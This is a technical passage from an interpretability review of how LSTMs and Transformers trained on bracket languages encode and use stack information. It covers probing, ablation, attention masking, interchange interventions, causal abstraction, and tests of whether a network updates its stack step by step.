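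Whole-sequence accuracy exaggerates the damage because one wrong prediction makes the whole string count as wrong. If a network got 95% of positions right and its errors were independent, it would get about 8% of 50-symbol strings entirely right. Per-position accuracy also fell in Singh's experiment, but less severely.

Removing a random direction is also a weak control. The output layer gives each bracket a score $v \cdot h + b$ and treats it as legal if the score is above zero. Removing $w$ lowers that score by $(v \cdot w)(w \cdot h)$. For a random $w$ in 64 dimensions, this averages $(v \cdot h)/64$, which is too small to change most predictions. A stricter control would remove a direction along which the vectors vary a lot for reasons unrelated to depth.

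Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers with a single attention head per layer on Dyck-(20,10) and on four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and up to 18 brackets open at once. They measured long-distance accuracy, the share of correct predictions for closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. In the harder languages, linear probes on the final layer explained 71% to 89% of the variation in depth. Removing the depth direction from the final layer did not lower accuracy.

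They also fitted a probe for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The number of dimensions they removed made a large difference:

| Dimensions removed, of 64 | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 30.1 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
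| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Removing the distance subspace affected the output less than removing a random one of the same size, so the probe had found directions that the output layer mostly doesn't use. But the probe predicted distance poorly. On new strings, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances and were worse overall than always guessing the average. Removing its directions may therefore have left most of the information about distance in place. The depth result is stronger because the depth probe worked well. However, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions of only one probe, whereas Elazar and colleagues kept fitting new probes and removing their directions until linear probes failed.

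Masking attention had a drastic effect. In the second layer, more than 98% of the attention from each scored position went to the matching opening bracket. Cutting that edge lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average over the four harder languages, compared with 0.014 for a random edge. A random edge carries almost no attention, so that comparison mostly restates how concentrated the attention was. It is more informative to compare the remaining accuracy with guessing:

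| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the edge masked | Guessing among the k types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without this edge, the networks did about as well as guessing the bracket type at random, evidently because they had no other source for the type of the top bracket. In another training run, the first layer did the look-up instead, so a researcher has to find the right edge before masking it.

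Sharma and colleagues got a similar result with English sentences built from a template, where the network had to match a verb to its subject across up to three distracting phrases. Masking the edge from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the first layer also contributed, and accuracy fell sharply only when they masked the edge in both layers.

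### Why the depth results are compatible

The two experiments scored different predictions, and these need different information from the final vector:

| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Shuffle-k | Dyck-(k,m) |
| Attention layers | 1 | 2 |
| Scored prediction | the set of legal next symbols | the type of a closing bracket |
| What the final vector must contain | whether each depth is zero | the type of the top bracket |
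| Effect of removing depth at the end | near-total failure on whole strings | none |

In Shuffle-k, any direction that orders the depths is likely to separate zero from the rest, and the output layer needs only that distinction. Singh's result shows that the output depends on this direction, but not that the network uses the exact depth. An interchange could test this by replacing a depth of 3 with 2, which should change nothing, and with 0, which should make the closing bracket illegal.

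In Dyck, at least one bracket is open whenever the network has to predict a closing bracket, and the depth doesn't determine which type comes next. Depth affects which symbols are legal when the stack is empty or full, but long-distance accuracy doesn't cover those cases. If Sharma and colleagues had scored whether the network stops opening brackets at the maximum depth, removing the depth direction might have lowered the score somewhat.

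The timing of the removal also matters, because ablating a vector after the attention step can't test what attention used. In the two-layer decoder that Yao and colleagues built by hand, the first layer computes the depth and the second uses it to find the matching bracket. Once the second layer has retrieved that bracket, the network no longer needs the depth to predict the closing bracket's type. A probe on the final layer could still decode the depth, but removing it there would be harmless even though the network had relied on it one step earlier.

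Sharma and colleagues also tested the earlier step by removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys that determine where the second layer attends. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. The directions that had seemed useless in the final vector were apparently involved in finding the bracket. This evidence is limited because the researchers don't report what happens when random directions are removed from the queries and keys. They also fitted the probes to the final layer, so these directions may not have encoded the same quantities one layer earlier.

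In BERT, the effect of removing information also depends on when it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by only about one point. Accuracy fell most when they removed it from the middle layers, between the fifth and the seventh.

An ablation can also leave the output unchanged because the information is still there. To find where the bracket type enters the prediction, Sharma and colleagues ran the model on a string with one opening bracket changed to the wrong type, then replaced a single vector with the one from the correct run. At the position that predicts the closing bracket, replacing the vector before the second layer's attention had no effect, while replacing it after the attention fully restored the correct prediction. They note that this full repair is guaranteed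 because no later step mixes positions.

The final vector must therefore contain the type of the top bracket, since the network computes the answer from that vector alone. Yet ablating the direction of their top-of-stack probe did far less harm than masking the edge, and they conclude that the network uses the top bracket in its attention pattern and not in this vector. More likely, the ablation was incomplete. A linear code for 20 bracket types can take up 19 dimensions, so removing one direction would leave most types distinguishable.

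Elazar and colleagues found that an ablation can also fail because later layers recover the removed property from information that linear probes missed. When they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible to the model, linear probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

### A stack subspace in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues removed a whole stack code from the middle of Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model, and checked that the removal had worked. They tested the model on strings with four bracket types. It had only partly learned to match brackets from its training on ordinary text and code, and chose the correct closing bracket in 61.4% of cases.

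The researchers first looked for the components that matter, by switching off each attention head and feed-forward network in turn. They assigned 26 components to five stages: encoding the current symbol, updating the stack, reading the required type, mapping it to a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction. Then they modelled the part of the hidden vector that depends on the stack as a sum over the occupied slots:

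$$\hat{h}_t = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d_t}\left(o_i + e_{i,s_i}\right)$$

Here $d_t$ is the depth, $o_i$ is a vector indicating that slot $i$ is occupied, and $e_{i,s_i}$ is a vector for the bracket type in that slot. The four type vectors for each slot sum to zero, so they span three dimensions. The occupancy vector adds a fourth, giving 24 dimensions for six slots.

Ji and colleagues removed these 24 dimensions from the outputs of eight components in layers 1 to 5 and let the rest of the network run. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they instead removed each of five random subspaces of the same size, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%. Because the later layers processed the altered vectors, this experiment tests the network's own computation, whereas Singh tested only the final output layer.

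The drop in accuracy doesn't measure only the loss of bracket types. An opening bracket was also legal at most of the scored positions, and 77% of the unaltered model's errors were opening brackets, so removing the stack code may have lowered accuracy partly by making the model favour them. The researchers therefore also compared the score of the correct closing bracket with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. After the removal, 37% of the original gap between these scores remained, so the model still had some preference for the right type. The two measures can differ considerably. Removing the code from the feed-forward network in layer 2 alone reduced the gap by 18% without lowering accuracy, while doing so in layer 3 reduced the gap by 23% and lowered accuracy by 18.7 points.

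To check what the ablation had removed, Ji and colleagues applied the earlier linear probes for the four lowest slots, without retraining them, to the altered vectors at layer 5. For this check, they removed the code only from the five feed-forward networks.

| Slot, from the bottom | Unaltered | Stack code removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 45% | 79% |
| 2 | 61% | 34% | 59% |
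| 3 | 57% | 37% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 21% | 49% |

The ablation clearly removed information about the stack, which Sharma and colleagues did not show for their top-of-stack direction. The probe for the bottom slot was still right 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so some of the information survived. New probes fitted to the altered vectors might recover more. The surviving information could explain part of the model's remaining preference for the correct closing bracket.

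On the longer strings of 128 symbols, removing the same code lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 20.9%. On brackets in natural contexts, it lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%, but that test had only 177 closing brackets.

These results from Pythia-1B are the best evidence so far that a network trained without stack labels uses a decodable stack code, but they don't show that it uses the lower slots as a stack. Each prediction needs only the top bracket, and the 24 dimensions encode the top bracket along with the rest of the stack. Testing a lower slot would require changing that slot alone and checking whether the model predicts a different closing bracket for it once the brackets above it have closed.

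Ji and colleagues came close to such a swap with one attention head in layer 14. They replaced the key of the matching opening bracket with a key from another string that had a different type of bracket at the same position. The head's attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063, so its attention depended on the content stored there and not just on the position. But the other string could also differ in depth, and they measured the head's attention, not whether the model switched to the other type of closing bracket.

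### Swapping one slot in an oracle-trained LSTM

No published study appears to have swapped stack slots in an LSTM trained on brackets. The LSTMs that Shi and colleagues trained with forced decomposition would suit the test well, because each slot already has its own segment of $h_t$, eight numbers long for Dyck-(3,5). Each entry of $h_t$ comes from the matching entry of $c_t$, so the same eight entries of $c_t$ are the natural place for the slot's memory. The test could run as follows:

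1. Run the LSTM on the base string `( [` and on the source string `{ [`, and save both pairs of $h_t$ and $c_t$.
2. In the base pair, replace the eight entries for the bottom slot with those from the source, in both vectors.
3. Continue the base run with `]`.
4. Compare the probabilities of the three closing brackets. If the LSTM uses the segment, `}` should now be the likeliest, where it would have been `)` without the swap.

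The researcher has to swap both the hidden vector $h_t$ and the cell state, because the cell state carries the memory forward, while $h_t$ only helps to set the gates and the new candidate values. When the LSTM pops `[`, it should keep the bottom slot unchanged, so its forget gate should be near 1 there. If the researcher had swapped only $h_t$, the old `(` would still be in the cell state and would probably reappear at the next step.

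| What changes | What the stack head reads right after the swap | Likeliest closing bracket after `]` |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `(` | `)` |
| $h_t$ only | `{` | probably `)` |
| $c_t$ only | `(` | probably `}` |
| Both | `{` | `}` |

The last column assumes that the LSTM uses the segment. If both vectors change and the stack head outputs `{`, but the LSTM still closes with `)`, then the LSTM would be using a copy of the bracket in another segment. The bottom slot's own segment would be decodable but unused.

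The experiment needs a few controls. Replacing all of $h_t$ and $c_t$ with the source run's values must make the LSTM behave exactly like the source run, so any deviation means a programming error. Using a source such as `( { } [`, which has the same stack but a different history, should not change the output. The two stacks should have equal heights, because putting an empty slot underneath a full one creates a stack that no string produces.

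Longer stacks allow a harder test. Replacing the middle slot of the base `( [ {` with that of the source `{ ( [` should give the stack `( ( {`, which occurs in neither run. The LSTM should then close with `}`, `)` and `)`. Choosing each closing bracket at random would get all three right one time in 27.

Under latent decomposition the slots have no preassigned segments, so the researcher has to search for them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to do this. Let z be $h_t$ and $c_t$ joined end to end, 82 numbers in this case. The method rotates z with a matrix Q, replaces some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

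$$z' = Q^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q z_{\text{base}} + D\,Q z_{\text{source}}\big)$$

The matrix D selects the coordinates to replace. Gradient descent adjusts Q until the swaps have the intended effect, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm would give. Csordás and colleagues used this kind of search to look for sequence positions in their GRUs.

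Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied it to LSTMs, joining $h_t$ and $c_t$ in the same way. Their networks read up to 20 symbols and then had to output the same number, so the memory was a count. A swap counted as successful only if every remaining output symbol was correct. In one small LSTM, two entries of the hidden vector closely followed the count but were not sufficient to control it, since swapping just those two worked only 40% of the time. A subspace found by a related linear search worked 83% of the time in an LSTM of the same size.

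The same test would be less informative for a Transformer decoder. Grant and colleagues found that their shallow Transformers recomputed the count from the earlier symbols at each step, so replacing the latest vector does not replace the model's memory of those symbols. For brackets, a researcher would have to replace the vector at the opening bracket, because later positions retrieve the bracket from there.

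### When the search supplies the answer

Interchange tests belong to a framework called causal abstraction. In this framework, an algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. An alignment map, such as the rotation Q, matches each variable to its part of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some map gives a perfect score. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden vectors and that, in every layer, each possible output has some vector that produces it. The network must also have enough units to match the algorithm's variables.

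The proof relies on a sufficiently complex map. Since each string has its own vector, such a map could use $h_t$ and $c_t$ to identify the string the LSTM has read, then compute its stack. After a swap, the map could return whatever vector makes the LSTM predict the required bracket. The LSTM would therefore pass the test without keeping its stack in slots. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about powerful probes has the same structure, but here the problem affects the intervention, which was supposed to settle the question that the probe could not.

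The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with random weights and a task that involves completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm tracks the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100%, although the models had learned nothing. Accuracy was low on test sentences with names absent from the map's training data, so much of that success came from memorising names.

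Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions makes it much harder to fit an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant quantities linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly. Some small recurrent networks do, such as the GRUs that use onion codes. A linear search might therefore miss a real stack in a narrow LSTM, but a search flexible enough to find it might also fit a stack that the network doesn't have.

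Linear maps can also produce false matches. Grant and colleagues found that, with general linear maps, the same GRUs matched two different counting programs more than 95% of the time. One program counts up and then down, and the other keeps two separate counts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how a false match can arise. Suppose one direction in the vector distinguishes `(` from `{` at the bottom of the stack but has no effect on the output, and an unrelated direction pushes the output towards `}`. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping the first also moves the vector along the second. The swap then produces the right bracket through a link that the network never uses.

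Changing a feature in a language model's hidden vectors can change its output even when the model hardly needs that feature to produce it. In Pythia-1B, a linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't agree with gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, a two-dimensional subspace seemed to hold the carried 1 in additions such as 27 + 64. Swapping in the value from a sum with no carry could change the answer from 91 to 81. But deleting the subspace only lowered the model's accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%.

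An oracle-trained LSTM with forced decomposition largely avoids these problems, because its segments are fixed before training and the swap needs no map. With latent decomposition, the researcher should restrict Q to rotations, test it on stacks not used in the search, and run the same search on an LSTM with random weights. Ablating the subspace for the bottom slot should then make the LSTM fail to close the bottom bracket but still produce the correct closing brackets before it. If the LSTM still closes the bottom bracket correctly, the swap probably worked through a false link, although networks can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

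## Different algorithms behind the same decoded stack

If a swap makes the network choose the right new closing bracket, it shows that the network uses its stack code, but not how the network produced that code. A PDA gets each stack from the previous one by a push or a pop, while a network might compute every stack from scratch using the whole string. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that a probe can decode the stack, that the decoded contents affect the output, and that the network updates them by pushing and popping.

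### Two procedures for the same stack

An updating procedure keeps the current stack and changes it when the next symbol arrives. A recomputing procedure keeps the string instead and looks up the bracket for each slot anew, as a decoder with one attention head per slot could do. On the running example, the two work as follows:

| Step | Symbol read | Updating: old stack and move | Recomputing: current depth and positions fetched | Stack afterwards |
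|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | empty, push `(` | depth 1, position 1 | `(` |
| 2 | `[` | `(`, push `[` | depth 2, positions 1 and 2 | `( [` |
| 3 | `]` | `( [`, pop `[` | depth 1, position 1 | `(` |
| 4 | `{` | `(`, push `{` | depth 2, positions 1 and 4 | `( {` |
| 5 | `}` | `( {`, pop `{` | depth 1, position 1 | `(` |
| 6 | `)` | `(`, pop `(` | depth 0, none | empty |

The two procedures produce the same stack at every step of every legal string, so a perfect stack score is consistent with both. Their outputs differ only if someone intervenes. For example, if a researcher overwrites the stack after step 3 so that it holds `[` instead of `(`, the updating procedure produces `[ {` at step 4. The recomputing procedure still produces `( {`, because it doesn't use the stack from earlier steps.

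### Cancelling matched pairs

Looking up opening brackets is not the only way to recompute a stack. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, analyse a method in which closed pairs cancel out. They consider two-layer decoders whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. In the second layer, let $s(x,y)$ be the attention score that a position with bracket y gives to an earlier bracket x, and let $v_x$ be x's value vector. The earlier bracket then contributes

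$$u(x,y) = e^{s(x,y)}\,v_x$$

to the attention output. The network rescales the total to a fixed length, so the softmax's usual division makes no difference.

A matched pair has no effect on what may legally follow it. If a is an opening bracket and ā its partner, their contributions should therefore cancel:

$$u(a,y) + u(\bar a,y) = 0$$

This has to hold for every closing bracket y that leaves something open. That requires the ratio between the two attention weights to be the same for all such y, so $s(a,y) - s(\bar a,y)$ can't depend on y. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. For example, if the opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, the partner's value vector must be twice as long and point the opposite way.

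They prove that the condition is necessary by inserting extra pairs. Take the prefix `( { }`, whose next closing bracket must be `)`, and insert β copies of `[ ]` after the first symbol. The stack stays the same, so the prediction should too. If each inserted pair adds a vector S to the original attention output v, the rescaled output is

$$\frac{v + \beta S}{\|v + \beta S\|}$$

As β grows, this approaches $S/\|S\|$ regardless of v. But only v depends on whether the string began with `(` or `[`. Suppose v is (1, 0) for `(` and (−1, 0) for `[`, and S is (0, 0.1). After 1,000 inserted pairs, the totals are (1, 100) and (−1, 100), which point in almost the same direction. The rest of the network will then give nearly the same prediction for both strings, although one needs `)` and the other `]`. A network that is right at every length must therefore have S = 0.

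The proof assumes that every bracket contributes to the output. For networks that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N, Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the effect of one pair is at most about 1/N of the effect of the brackets that matter.

They also construct a network that satisfies the condition and predicts perfectly. Each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction in the attention output. After `( [ { }`, the contributions of `{` and `}` cancel, which leaves the directions for `(` at depth 1 and `[` at depth 2. A feed-forward network then picks out the top bracket. Although this network doesn't push or pop anything either, a probe on its attention output could decode the whole stack, including the lower brackets that Yao and colleagues' look-up network never fetches.

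### Uniform attention and trained networks

The balance condition constrains attention so little that even uniform attention satisfies it. If every score is 0, the difference between any two scores is also 0, and the brackets in a closed pair cancel as long as their value vectors are exact opposites. The first layer can also use uniform attention, since depth is just a count, but it needs a start symbol because `(` and `( (` would otherwise have the same average. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy. Such a network's attention map is identical for all strings of the same length, so it contains no information about which brackets are in the string.

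Networks trained without constraints on their attention mostly didn't learn the look-up pattern. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(2,4) strings shorter than 28 symbols. All of them predicted the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention maps did not concentrate on the last unmatched opening bracket. The paper does not report how many did.

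The paper measures how much the attention maps differed between random starts, as the sum of squared differences between two maps. On one 16-symbol string, the average over 40 starts was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for pairs of random maps. Random maps are all spread out and so resemble each other, whereas two sharply focused maps can differ completely, so these averages don't show that the trained attention was nearly random. In another experiment with strings of 19 symbols, the second-layer maps of two-layer networks differed by 7.0 to 9.3 on average, well above the random figure of 3.33. The measure shows that the networks' attention differed, but it can't show what share of the networks used a look-up.

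These results contrast with the sharp look-ups that Ebrahimi et al. and Sharma et al. found. The number of bracket types may partly explain the difference. Wen et al.'s cancelling network needs a direction for every combination of type and depth, which means 8 directions for Dyck-(2,4) but 200 for Dyck-(20,10). Sharma et al.'s vectors for Dyck-(20,10) had at most 64 dimensions. But the number of types can't be the whole explanation, because Ebrahimi et al. saw look-ups with only two types.

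Wen and colleagues tested whether training a network to be balanced helps it on long strings. They put up to four nested pairs of closed brackets in front of a string and added a loss that penalised any change in the network's predictions on the string itself. This reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Among networks trained on complete strings without this loss, the less balanced ones were also less accurate at these lengths. This correlation disappeared for networks trained on prefixes that could end with brackets still open, although the extra loss still helped them. Balance is therefore more useful as a training target than for predicting which ordinarily trained networks will handle long strings.

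### Shortcuts and two ways to track a state

Earlier work had already proposed that a Transformer can reach the right state without passing through the previous ones. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the string length T. A recurrent network applies transitions one after another, but a Transformer can combine several transitions into one. In the running example, the effect of `( [` on any stack is "push `(`, push `[`", and the effect of `] {` is "pop `[`, push `{`". Their combined effect is "push `(`, push `{`", which gives the stack after step 4 without using the stack after step 3.

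Since each layer can join blocks twice as long as the layer below, about $\log_2 T$ layers are enough. The paper proves that this works for every finite-state automaton, including those that recognize bounded bracket languages. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers. For the rest, such as one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, a widely held conjecture about circuits would be false if a fixed number were enough.

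Li, Guo and Andreas looked for such methods in language models. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), they fine-tuned models on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. The models learned to predict the arrangement reached so far at every position, which is oracle training for a state without a stack. Most experiments used Pythia-160M.

They found two methods. An associative method joins blocks of permutations in the way just described. A parity-associative method first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the arrangements, and then uses a block-joining process to choose among the others. Both produce the correct arrangement at the end, so a probe on the last layer alone can't separate them. The researchers compared several other measurements:

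| Measurement | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arrangements a probe can read | grows roughly exponentially with depth | grows roughly exponentially with depth |
| Whether a probe can read odd or even | only in the last layer, or never | from early layers on |
| Attention heads that pick out odd permutations | none found | present in early layers |
| Order of learning | parity and arrangement together | parity first |
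| Longer sequences | both fail at the same length | arrangement fails before parity |

They also changed the first permutation of a sequence and then, at one layer, restored the original vectors at positions 1 to t. If the original answer came back, information about the first permutation had not yet moved beyond position t. In associative models, the number of positions they had to restore roughly doubled with each layer, as expected from block-joining. A step-by-step method would add one position per layer. In parity-associative models, restoring the early positions in the middle layers recovered everything about the answer except whether it was odd or even, because the parity information had already reached the end of the sequence.

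Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating. This is unsurprising for long sequences, since 100 successive updates would need about 100 layers and Pythia-160M has 12. More surprisingly, models trained with labels for the correct state at every step could still learn different algorithms when only the order of the training data differed. This supports Shi and colleagues' suspicion, based on recognition scores after oracle training, that a Transformer need not work like a PDA.

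The researchers point out that their measurements are necessary but not sufficient signs of each method, so a model could show all the signs and still do something more complicated. The parity step is specific to permutations, but a network can split the work on brackets in a similar way, by first counting the depth and then finding the bracket types, as Yao and colleagues' decoder does.

### What single components cannot settle

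If so many attention patterns can solve the task, a researcher can't infer the algorithm from one of them, even one that looks meaningful. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to copy bracket strings, and its attention seemed to go only to closing brackets. That pattern has nothing to do with copying, which the network could do through the residual connection that bypasses attention.

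A similar theorem holds for weights. Deleting connections from a large random network in two different ways can approximate two Transformers that do different things, and the two pruned networks can still share any one weight matrix chosen in advance.

This is an argument against inferring an algorithm from a single component, but it doesn't rule out intervening on the running network. Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work on whole circuits. Such interventions can distinguish a look-up from cancellation. Cutting the attention edge to the top bracket should harm both methods, since a look-up loses its answer and a cancelling network loses one term of its sum. Cutting the edge to a closed bracket should affect them differently. In `( ) [ { }`, if the last position can't attend to `)`, nothing cancels the first `(`, and a cancelling network would treat both `(` and `[` as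 open at depth 1. A look-up network would be almost unaffected. When Sharma and colleagues cut random edges, accuracy barely fell, as expected with a look-up. Researchers have to repeat such tests on each trained network, because one of Sharma and colleagues' networks did the look-up in a different layer.

Wen and colleagues' result is also one of the reasons Ji and colleagues give for using interventions to establish their bracket circuit in Pythia-1B. They assign one stage of the circuit, labeled "Update the stack", to layers 1 to 5. They base this on accuracy collapsing when they remove the stack code from these layers' outputs, but the removal would have the same effect if the layers rebuilt the stack from the prefix instead of updating it. The layers can't be carrying out the pushes and pops one after another, because five layers have room for only five successive updates and the test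 strings were far longer than that.

### Testing the update itself

To identify an update rule, a researcher would edit the stack code at step t, let the network read one more symbol, and check whether the code at step t+1 follows the automaton's transition from the edited stack. For an LSTM, let $z_t$ be $h_t$ and $c_t$ together, F the computation of one step, and D the head or probe that reads the stack. The researcher changes $z_t$ to $z'_t$ so that it encodes another stack γ′, and then checks whether

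$$D(F(z'_t, x)) = \Delta(\gamma', x)$$

where $\Delta(\gamma', x)$ is the stack that the automaton would have after reading x with γ′ in memory. Suppose an LSTM has read `( [`:

| Edit to the stack code | Next symbol | Code at t+1 if the update uses the edit | Code at t+1 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottom slot becomes `{` | `]` | `{` | `(` |
| top slot becomes `{` | `(` | `( { (` | `( [ (` |
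| top slot becomes empty | `{` | `( {` | `( [ {` |

The last row tests whether the LSTM uses the code to decide where to push. Some combinations of edit and next symbol can't show whether the edit had an effect. For example, if the top slot becomes `{` and the next symbol is `}`, the pop removes the edited slot, and the code should be `(` either way. Dyck-(3,5) has 363 possible pushes and 363 possible pops, so a researcher could check every informative transition.

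The edit must leave the rest of $z_t$ unchanged. If it replaced the whole vector with one from another run, the test would measure only how well D decodes ordinary strings.

This test suits an LSTM because $z_t$ is all the network carries forward. In the hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues, each slot of the cell state has its own forget and input gates, so its update is easy to compare with the automaton's. If a slot's forget gate is near 1 and its input gate near 0, an edited bracket survives to the next step. But a trained LSTM might keep the memory it relies on elsewhere, perhaps in an onion code, and rewrite the readable slots from it at each step. An edit to the slots would then disappear at step t+1, even though the slots were perfectly decodable.

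Slots could also pass the transition test without affecting the output, because oracle training rewards an LSTM for keeping them correct whether or not its next-symbol predictions depend on them. The test therefore can't replace the swaps used to check the closing bracket.

Running the test on networks whose algorithm is known would show whether it works. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes a hand-built LSTM that runs a PDA with a stack of up to k items in 2k + 1 units. This network should pass the test if the edits are suitable. The same paper's LSTM for finite-state automata clears its cell state at every step and carries the automaton's state forward only through $h_t$, whereas Hewitt and colleagues' design stores the stack in $c_t$. A researcher who doesn't know which vector a trained LSTM uses should therefore edit both.

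In a Transformer decoder, editing the last layer's $h_t$ can't change the code at t+1, because later positions don't attend to that vector. An edit in a lower layer can reach later positions, but they can still attend to the original brackets and recompute the old stack. If the model fails the test, that suggests recomputation, provided the edit was in a layer and form that later positions could have used.

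The researcher could also edit the earlier positions until they all agree with the new stack. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) does something like this in the language model GPT-OSS. The paper treats each position's vector as also encoding all the preceding symbols, so it changes many positions at once. On average, 31 kinds of edit had the intended effect 90% of the time. But editing the whole history is close to giving the network a different string, and both procedures would produce the new stack. Singh, whose ablation changed only the final vectors, lists passing edited states through the network as future work.

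A Transformer does have an explicit transition if it writes each state into its text. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* found that training with these written steps, and with attention biased towards recent symbols, leads Transformers to the step-by-step solution. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, examined a GPT-2-like network that reads a series of inputs and writes the state after each one. The automata had 60 states. The last feed-forward layer accounted for 72% of the rise in the correct state's score, and the researchers could assign 90% of its neurons to particular next states. Each of these neurons responds to the combinations of previous state and current input that lead to its state.

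The transition test is simple here and needs no probe, because a researcher can edit the last written state and check whether the next one follows from the edited state. However, the test would identify a rule for updating a state written in the text, and an ordinary decoder that writes only brackets has no written state to update.
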